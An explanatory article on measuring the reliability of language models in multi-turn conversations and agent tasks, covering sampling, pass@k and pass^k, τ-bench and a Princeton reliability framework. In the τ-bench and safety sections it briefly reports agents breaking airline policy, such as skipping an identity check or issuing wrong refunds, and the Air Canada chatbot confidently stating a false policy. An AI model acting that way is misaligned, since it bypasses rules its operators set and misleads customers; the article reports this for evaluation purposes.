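# Reliability and verifiability of language models in multi-turn tasks

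## How a language model carries on a conversation

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People often don't put everything they want into one message. They ask, read the reply, add a detail they had left out and ask for a change. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a *multi-turn task* is a task whose information, decisions or actions are spread over several turns. Examples are planning a trip by chat and repairing a program with an assistant that can run the code.

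A language model may complete a multi-turn task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the user may have no easy way to tell whether it succeeded. Both problems start with how the model produces a reply and what text it works from at each turn.

### Drawing the next word

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and further training makes it useful as an assistant. The model still writes every reply one token at a time.

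At each step the model assigns a score to every token it could write next. Before the scores become probabilities, the software divides each of them by a setting, the *temperature*. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and favours the leading candidate, and a high one squeezes them together. The database company Neo4j works this through for three candidate words in its teaching material:

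| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Changing the temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always picks the top-scoring token. Replies can still vary in practice, and Anthropic warns users of its models to expect this. According to the programming site Real Python, users cannot lower the temperature on Anthropic models released after Claude Opus 4.6, because the interface rejects any value other than 1.0.

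The same question, sent twice, can therefore get two different replies. Often only the wording differs. But the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked, so an early difference can change the rest of the reply, including the answer. That is why researchers have a model attempt the same task many times. Each complete attempt, from the first message to the last, is called a *run*.

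### What the model receives at each turn

A model keeps no memory from one turn to the next. It appears to remember because it receives the earlier messages of the conversation, called the *history*, again at every turn. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* says to "send the full conversation history with each request". The developer's program adds the model's latest reply and then the user's next message to a list, and sends the whole list. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise describes each request as independent and stateless.

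Both companies can also store the conversation for the developer. Anthropic introduced a trial version, called message threads, in November 2026. Its *Release notes* explain that later requests then carry only the new messages. The model still works from the whole history, and OpenAI still charges for the earlier tokens as input even when its own server supplies them.

A conversation's history cannot grow forever, because every model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens that it can handle in one request. For one 2024 version of GPT-4o, the limit is 128,000. Some long conversations may go wrong because they reach this limit, but that can't be the general explanation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models failed in conversations of fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most of the tasks it tested fitted within 8,000.

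The conversation history includes the model's own earlier replies, labeled "assistant". This label does not distinguish a guess from a result, or show that the model wrote the text. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves, while OpenAI's reference pages say that its models' interface presumes such messages are earlier output. Some newer systems also send back the reasoning that the model produced before it replied. This gives the model a fuller history to work from, but also carries forward any wrong assumptions in the reasoning.

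A *system prompt* usually precedes the user's messages. A glossary from the University of Virginia describes it as a hidden prompt that sets rules of behaviour for the entire conversation, such as the model's tone or role. In OpenAI's scheme, the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's when they conflict. The system prompt can also hold information. For example, Laban and colleagues put the description of a database there when they asked models to write database queries.

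The last component is the *tool call*, a request the model writes in a fixed format that names a function and the values to pass to it. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the history, and the model continues from there. In one of the tasks that Laban and colleagues used, a user wants 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify, and the correct output is a set of function calls with those artists and durations. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, and so change something outside the conversation. A *trace* is the ordered record of all the messages and tool calls in a run.

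### Who plays the user, and who grades

Testing a model in thousands of conversations with real people would cost too much, so researchers often use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the user's part. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the complete task and told it to act like a lazy user in a hurry who reveals at most one piece of information per message.

When there is no exact answer to compare results with, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that such judges catch nuance in open-ended work, but that their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders.

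The difficulty of grading depends a good deal on the type of conversation. In what Laban and colleagues call episodic conversations, each turn is a small task of its own. Their example is translation. They gave a model a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and at each turn it had to translate everything so far into English. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, so a grader could mark each pair separately. Receiving the text in portions did not lower the models' scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the whole document at once and 42.1 with the portions, and GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. The researchers concede that BLEU is crude and misses much of what holds a document together, so the result is weaker evidence about translation quality than about the structure of the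 task.

A user who wants a database query might open with "Let's find large stores". The second message says that size should depend on the number of products, the third defines a large store as one with more products than the average store, and the fourth asks for the names only. Each message changes the whole query. It is hard to say what query would be correct after the first message, because the user has not yet defined "large". The best reply at that point would probably be to ask what it means, but a grader who looks only for correct queries cannot give credit for that.

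Laban and colleagues argue that most earlier tests of conversation were episodic and therefore made models look better than they are. In their own experiments, they split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. They hypothesize that models have trouble when a task requires them to generate something new, the request has at least three parts, and each part changes the entire solution. But the translation test is the only contrasting case they ran.

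### The house-resale problem

One of their tasks comes from GSM8K, a collection of elementary-school math word problems. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The increase is 1.5 × $80,000 = $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000 in all, so his profit is $70,000.

The problem is easy to misread even in a single message, because it may be unclear what the 150% applies to. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), which presents a method for getting varied answers from a model, prints two solutions. One gives a profit of $70,000, while the other applies the 150% to the full $130,000, values the house at $325,000 and gives a profit of $195,000. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), GPT-4.1, used as a judge, marks down an answer to the same problem for this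 misreading.

In Laban and colleagues' conversational version of the problem, the simulated user first says only that a friend, Josh, has sold his home and that the user wants to know the profit. The price, the repairs and the rise in value each come in a separate message. The simulated user chooses what to reveal next, so the repairs may well come last. Suppose, as an illustration, that the second message gives the price and the third gives the rise in value. If the model answers at that point, it will compute $200,000 − $80,000 and report a profit of $120,000. The subtraction is correct, but the answer depends on the unstated and mistaken assumption that Josh had no other costs.

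The user then mentions the $50,000 in repairs. The model now receives all four user messages along with its own statement that the profit is $120,000. It can still subtract the repairs and get the correct answer, $70,000, but the old figure could lead it to a wrong one. It may keep $120,000 as the profit, assuming that the rise in value already accounts for the repairs. Or it may mistake $120,000 for the sale price, subtract costs of $130,000 and report a loss of $10,000. The correct solution also uses $120,000, but as the rise in value, not the profit. The model can avoid the problem by starting again from the user's four messages. If it edits its last answer instead, it has to notice that it mistook the rise in value for the profit.

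There is some direct evidence from this same problem that a wrong figure in the text can lead a model to repeat it. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B a worked solution that stopped too early and presented the house's new value, $200,000, as the profit. The solution was followed by a cue word, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", to prompt the model to reconsider. After either word, the model again gave $200,000 as the profit.

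A longer case comes from a run that Laban and colleagues print in full. The user asked for the total calories in Andrew's pastries but at first gave no details. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, replied by inventing four pastries, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories. Over the next five messages, the user revealed that Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The correct total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000. When the user said that mini pastries have a third of the calories, the model adjusted the figure for the croissant it had invented. Its final answer was 45,000, which counts only the muffins. The researchers think the invented material complicated the conversation until the model lost track of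 the original request. That seems plausible, though one run by a weak model cannot establish it.

### Reliability and verifiability

As a first definition, *reliability* is doing the task properly every time. It is a property of many runs, so one correct result of $70,000 is little evidence of it. *Verifiability* is being able to establish that the task was done properly. It depends more on the task and the evidence a run leaves behind than on the model.

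A task can be verifiable even if the agent performing it is unreliable. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by telling the user that the flight is booked. One query to the airline's database shows whether the reservation exists. If the agent makes the right booking in seven runs out of ten, the airline can identify all three failures, but three in ten customers still have no seat.

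Conversely, an agent that writes market surveys could be reliable without being verifiable. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether such a survey is comprehensive, and that the facts it should reflect keep changing. Even if the agent produced a sound survey every time, its clients could not establish this and would have to take each survey on trust. The example has to stay hypothetical, because proving that all the surveys were sound would require a way to verify them.

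## Reliability and average ability told apart

Two models can each succeed in 60% of their runs on the same set of tasks in different ways. One might solve the same six tasks in ten every time and never solve the other four, while the other solves each task in six runs out of ten. Their average scores are identical, but someone who used both regularly would probably notice a large difference. Researchers capture this difference by looking at how scores vary between runs of the same task.

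### Mean score, aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times for every model and type of conversation. They scored each run from 0 to 100, and a task that a model can only pass or fail gets either 100 or 0. From the scores S_1, …, S_N on one task they compute

P = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

P is the mean score. A is the *aptitude*, an estimate of the model's score in a very good run. U is the *unreliability*, the gap in score between a very good run and a very bad one. A model's overall P, A and U are their averages over all the tasks.

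If ten summaries of the same documents score 20, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 100, P is 60. The 90th percentile lies between the two highest scores, but the definition above does not specify where. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, interpolates linearly between neighbouring scores by default, which gives a 90th percentile of 82 and a 10th percentile of 38. A is therefore 82 and U is 44. A model that scored 60 all ten times would have the same P, but its A would be 60 and its U would be 0.

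### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For pass-or-fail tasks, one can also ask how a series of runs would turn out. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can let a model write several programs and keep one that passes the tests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wanted a measure for customer service, where every customer needs the right result. Their benchmark has agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They proposed *pass^k*, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If the success rate on a task is p and the runs are independent, then

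pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, both are simply the average success rate.

A tester does not know p, only that c out of n runs succeeded. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate the two quantities for each task by counting:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those choices that contain only successes. With six successes in ten runs, for example, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is one third.

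The online guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives a simpler formula, (c/n)^k. It is exact if c/n is the true success rate, but it overestimates pass^k on average when c/n comes from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is 90%, for example, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Over many repetitions of a ten-run test, the simple formula averages about 55%. The counting formula gives 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine and about 2% for eight, and it averages the correct 43%.

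Another mistake is to average the success rates of all the tasks and then raise that average to the power k. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. If it succeeds 100% of the time on half the tasks and 80% on the other half, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is (100% + 17%) / 2, or about 58%. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This is correct for a single task, but for a set of tasks it is correct only if they all have the same success rate.

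A model's success rate usually varies from task to task. GPT-4o's average success rate on the shop tasks was about 61%, and Yao and colleagues report a pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, of about 25%. If GPT-4o had a 61% success rate on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less than 61% of the time on others. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, who could word the same request differently each time.

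*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, *outcome consistency*. For a task with success rate p it is (2p − 1)², which is then averaged over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is the probability that two runs have the same outcome, p² + (1 − p)², rescaled from a range of one half to 1 to a range of 0 to 1.

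### Equal averages, different failures

The table shows all these measures for the two models that average 60% and the two that average 90%. The values for A and U assume ten runs per task, with the number of successes exactly matching the success rate.

| Success rates | P | A | U | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest (all-or-nothing) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
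| 60% on every task (hit-and-miss) | 60 | 100 | 100 | over 99.9% | 1.7% | 0.04 |
| 90% on every task | 90 | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90 | 100 | 50 | over 99.9% | 58% | 0.68 |

Rabanser and colleagues also compare two agents with 60% accuracy, one that always solves the same 60% of tasks and one that solves any given task 60% of the time. They consider the first far more manageable. A company can leave the tasks it solves to the agent and give the others to people, provided the company can tell which are which. It may well be able to if customers keep making the same few requests, because testing will show which ones the agent gets wrong. But if a request is unlike anything the company has tested, the first agent is as unpredictable as the second, since either has a 60% chance of getting it right.

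The hit-and-miss model is better when a program can check the answers and failed attempts have only minor consequences. It will solve almost any task in the set within eight attempts, while the all-or-nothing model gains nothing from a second attempt.

The measures disagree about the models that average 90%. The model with the same success rate on every task is much more reliable by U (10 against 50) but less reliable by pass^8 and outcome consistency. This happens because U is calculated from percentiles of scores that can only be 0 or 100.

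### What the success rate already settles

If only the outcome counts, a model's reliability on a single pass-or-fail task depends entirely on its success rate p. The task has only two possible scores, so p fixes their whole distribution, and U, pass^k and outcome consistency can all be calculated from it. Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of raw capability, but that cannot be true in this case. Two models with the same success rate are equally reliable on the task, and a developer cannot change a model's reliability on it without changing how often it succeeds.

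U is also a rather crude function of p. With ten runs and linear interpolation, it can take only three values:

| Successes in ten runs | A | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

A model that solves a task in two runs out of ten gets the same A and U as one that solves it in eight, and only P differs. With nine successes, U depends on the interpolation method. Among NumPy's alternatives to linear interpolation, taking the nearest recorded score would make U 0, and taking the lower of the two neighbouring scores would make it 100.

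Chance also distorts U when it is measured from ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all ten runs about 35% of the time, in nine about 39% of the time, and in eight or fewer about 26% of the time. Three tests of the same model on the same task could therefore give U values of 0, 10 and 100. Over many tasks, U would average about 30 for this model, not the 10 in the table of models. For the model with success rates of 100% and 80%, it would average about 33. A real test of U would therefore barely distinguish the two models, although their pass^8 differs by 15 percentage points.

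Outcome consistency has no such jumps, but it is not independent of ability either. If m is the average success rate and V is the variance of the success rates across tasks, then the average outcome consistency is

(2m − 1)² + 4V

The term (2m − 1)² depends only on average ability and is 0.04 for both models that average 60%. The all-or-nothing model gets its remaining 0.96 from V, because its success rates differ as much as possible across tasks. V is zero for the hit-and-miss model. A model that averages 90% scores at least 0.64, however its failures are distributed across tasks. Raising the success rate on every task from 60% to 90% would therefore raise outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.64 without any separate improvement in reliability.

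In a preprint from February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues had tried to remove this dependence on the success rate by dividing the variance of the outcomes on each task by p(1 − p). But p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so the division leaves only a constant. With five runs per task, the formula gives −0.25 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. In the later version, Rabanser and colleagues use (2p − 1)² and thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

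A and U can show how a model's failures are distributed across tasks, which an average alone does not. On pass-or-fail tasks, leaving aside those with one or nine successes, A is the percentage of tasks that the model solves at least some of the time, and U is the percentage that it solves only some of the time. A − U is therefore the percentage that it always solves.

Laban and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model whose P drops from 90 to 60 when the user reveals the tasks piece by piece. Given complete instructions, the model always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, so A is 90 and U is 0. There are several ways for P to reach 60:

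- The model still solves six tasks every time but never solves the other four. A falls to 60 and U stays at 0.
- It solves the same nine tasks as before, but only in six or seven runs out of ten. A stays at 90 and U rises to 90.
- It always solves three tasks, solves five in six runs out of ten, and never solves the remaining two. A is 80 and U is 50. (The paper prints 60 for U, but its own definition gives 50.)

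The researchers say that their real results look most like the mixed case, with a small loss of aptitude and a large loss of reliability. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Trying again may be enough if the model still solves a task in six runs out of ten, since it can evidently produce the right answer, but is unlikely to help if the model never solves the task. An occasional success is weaker evidence of ability when there are few possible answers, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions would also get an A of 100 on most of them.

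On graded tasks, however, the mean does not determine the spread. The ten summaries scored from 20 to 100 have the same P as ten that all score 60, but a different U. Only two of the six kinds of task that Laban and colleagues used, captioning and summarizing, have graded scores. On the other four, an average U of 50 would mean that about half the tasks had mixed results, not that a typical answer's score changed by 50 points from run to run.

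Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that below it, one model may fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks in each run. This is a good reply about a set of tasks, as the all-or-nothing and hit-and-miss models illustrate, but it does not make reliability separate from average ability on each task. Some of their other measures are more plausibly separate because they cover more than the outcome. For instance, an agent might succeed every time but use 1,000 tokens in one run and 50,000 in the next.

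### An agent that always fails

An agent that fails every task in every run gets the best possible scores for U (0) and outcome consistency (1). Few people would call that agent reliable, so its pass^k of 0 fits the ordinary meaning of the word better.

It also fits the meaning in engineering. Rabanser and colleagues cite the classical definition of reliability as the chance that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. They hesitate to apply it to agents because it is unclear what mix of requests an agent will face, under what conditions it will work and what should count as a failure. For example, an agent may reach the correct result by an unsafe route. These difficulties are real, but they don't make repeated failure a form of reliability. Outcome consistency is better understood as a measure of repeatability, to be reported alongside the success rate.

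On its own, outcome consistency can make an improved agent look worse. If a developer improves an agent from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways. Smaller models may also fail more of the tasks every time, which counts as consistent. Comparing models on tasks that each of them solves at least occasionally would help separate the two explanations.

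According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails every one of many runs of a task, the most common reason is that the task is broken. In one benchmark, a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader looked for the file in one particular place. An agent that always saves the file elsewhere will fail every run, and the flawed task will raise the agent's consistency score.

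### Choosing a measure

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must work every time. Choosing a model by its pass@k makes sense only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt and the failed attempts do no harm. A programmer who can test whether each program works can reasonably choose this way. But a pass@8 of 99.9% is of little use to someone who receives eight different legal opinions and can't tell which is right, or to a company whose agent refunds the wrong customer in one of the failed attempts.

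For a single attempt that can't be undone, such as a large bank transfer, the relevant number is the success rate on that kind of task. A benchmark average is a poor substitute when success rates vary a lot between tasks. Ten successful test runs are also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails one time in ten will pass all ten about 35% of the time.

For a service that handles the same request repeatedly, pass^k gives the chance of handling k requests without a failure. It becomes less informative when k is large. An agent with a 99% success rate has almost no chance of handling 1,000 requests without a mistake, but a company would learn more from the expected number of failures, which is ten. To divide the work between agents and people, the company needs the success rate on each kind of request, or at least the share that the agent always gets right.

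How high these numbers need to be depends on whether someone reviews the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. With a reviewer, the number of errors that get through depends on both how many the agent makes and how many the reviewer catches.

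## Consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failure in agents

A success rate does not show how an agent handles a reworded request, whether it can tell when it has failed, or how much damage its failures do. Studying these questions in conversation requires tasks in which the agent can change something and a program can check the change. τ-bench, the benchmark for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, consists of such tasks. A group at Princeton University later used part of it to compare 15 models.

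### A customer, a policy and a database

In τ-bench, the agent receives a written policy and tools that read or change the database of a shop or an airline. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these things, she wants the one that saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The correct outcome is to return only the bottle. The agent may look up anything and word its messages freely. At the end, a program counts the run as a success only if the database exactly matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the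 figures 54.04 and 41.64.

The tools enforce only part of the policy. For example, they reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for. In one airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead.

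This kind of grading requires each task to have a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for faulty tasks. They acknowledge that a run can pass even when the agent breaks the policy. For example, if the agent returns the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, the database still ends up in the correct state.

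In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 35% of runs on the airline tasks, compared with about 61% on the shop tasks. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in 79.5% of runs on 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The two airline figures are not directly comparable, because the Princeton group left out 24 tasks with errors.

### Four questions about an agent

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took their framework from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to plan for failure. They divide reliability into four dimensions.

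*Consistency* means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For example, an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times might approve it three times and deny it twice. Outcome consistency measures this kind of variation in results. Two other measures compare the agent's actions between runs, one by how often it takes each type of action and the other by their order. A fourth compares the resources each run uses, such as time and money. Even if every customer gets the right refund, an agent is harder to audit when it takes different steps each time.

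*Robustness* is whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change. The researchers make tools fail, change the format of the data (14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, for instance) and reword the request. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same service as one who writes "cancel my subscription". To measure robustness, the researchers divide the success rate under changed conditions by the ordinary success rate and cap the result at 1.

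*Predictability* is about whether the agent can recognize when it is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100. *Calibration* measures how closely its confidence matches its success rate, so that it should succeed on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A third measure combines the two. If c_i is the agent's confidence on attempt i, as a fraction, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over N attempts

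predictability = 1 − (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

An airline could use these confidence reports to pass requests to its staff when the agent is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer, with no sign of uncertainty, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

*Safety*, in their narrow sense, is about how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, reads the trace and looks for violations such as an incorrect refund or a missing identity check. In one of their examples, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. A check of the database alone would miss this. The judge's ratings translate into a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

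safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs)

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They prefer to treat safety as a hard limit that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

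That is a sensible precaution, but the safety score is itself an average, so a disaster of the highest severity in 1% of runs still gives a score of 0.99. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a safety score of 0.96 for that model, with violations in 6.4% of runs and an average severity of 0.6. An agent that committed only minor violations, but in 15% of its runs, would get the same score. An airline setting a hard limit would need to know how many severe violations occurred and what the agent did in each.

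### How the 15 models scored

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dates from March 2024, and the newest are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, the models were tested on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web, read files and run code to find short answers. GAIA has no simulated customer, so its results are less relevant to conversation. The protocol specifies five runs of each task. The temperature was 0 for models that allow it, while reasoning models ran at their default settings.

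Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives average scores over both benchmarks. These are the scores of six of the models:

| Model | Released | Success rate | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
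| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. GPT-5.5's consistency also varies considerably with the type of task, at 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

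The contrast between ability and reliability is partly due to their scales. Claude 3 Haiku fails five times out of six but still has an overall reliability of 0.69, which leaves later models less room to improve on reliability than on success rate. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by about two thirds for success rate and by about half for overall reliability. Reliability still lags, but by less than it does in the raw scores. Nearly all of the gain in reliability comes from predictability, while consistency is the same for both models.

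### Is the confidence better, or only the success rate?

The researchers find that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but calibration can improve without any change in how well a model judges its own work. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have an error of 0 on every success and 1 on every failure, so its predictability would equal its success rate. Its calibration would also equal its success rate, so both scores would rise whenever the agent succeeded more often, even though its confidence would never contain any information.

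Some of Google's models come close to this on the airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 59% and a calibration score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 82% and 0.83. Their discrimination scores were 0.53 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5.5 did better at a similar success rate to Gemini 3.1 Pro's (79.5%). Its calibration score was 0.89 and its discrimination score was 0.72, so its confidence seems to carry some information about whether it succeeded.

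On GAIA, the researchers report that discrimination has stagnated or worsened. A model may therefore estimate its overall success rate well but still be unable to identify the tasks it got wrong. An airline would need that ability to decide which requests to pass to its staff.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format. The scores for failing tools are weak evidence of robustness. The test selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the test software retries each of these calls up to three times on the agent's behalf. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, and only about 2% of all calls would return an error to the agent.

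Rewording the tasks made more difference. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One version begins "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". On the reworded GAIA tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell to 69% of its usual level. On the reworded airline tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate did not fall, while that of GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, fell to 87% of its usual level, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

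Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm in customer service because there are only a few valid sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a completely different search. Robustness scores also favour weak models, because their success rates have little room to fall. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a perfect score for robustness to rewording, despite a success rate of 20.5%.

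### Which tasks vary from run to run

The published scores make it possible to work out how many airline tasks had mixed results. They fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (26 × 3), and no number of successes in 130 runs (26 × 5) would round to it. With three runs, a task with mixed results has an outcome consistency of 1/9, and any other task has 1. The average therefore gives the number of mixed tasks, and the success rate narrows down how the rest divide:

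| Model | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 10–12 | 8 | 6–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 12–15 | 10 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 18–19 | 6 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 19 | 4 | 3 |

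Inconsistency has clearly persisted, since even the best of these models gave mixed results on four of 26 tasks, and three runs will not reveal every task that an agent fails only occasionally. But outcome consistency understates the progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. The number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five, while the share solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 46–50% to 69–73%. Most of that gain must have come from tasks that GPT-5.2 failed in all three runs, which already counted as perfectly consistent.

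The table also helps to explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher on consistency than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved no more tasks in every run than Pro did. It never solved six to eight of the tasks, compared with one to four for Pro. Repeated failure is enough to account for Flash's higher score on these tasks, though with so few tasks the difference could also be due to chance.

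The researchers also found that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. GPT-5.5 averages 0.79 for the mix of actions and 0.67 for their order. The formulas themselves produce part of this gap. If one run consists of three different actions and another takes the same three in the same order but repeats the last one once, the mix scores about 0.98 and the order 0.75.

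### Would a more capable model simply be more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that capable agents will also be reliable, but only for a perfect agent, just as a classifier that makes no mistakes is fair to every group. They expect agents to remain far from perfect as new, harder benchmarks appear, and add that an agent can do well on a benchmark and still fail when someone rephrases the tasks.

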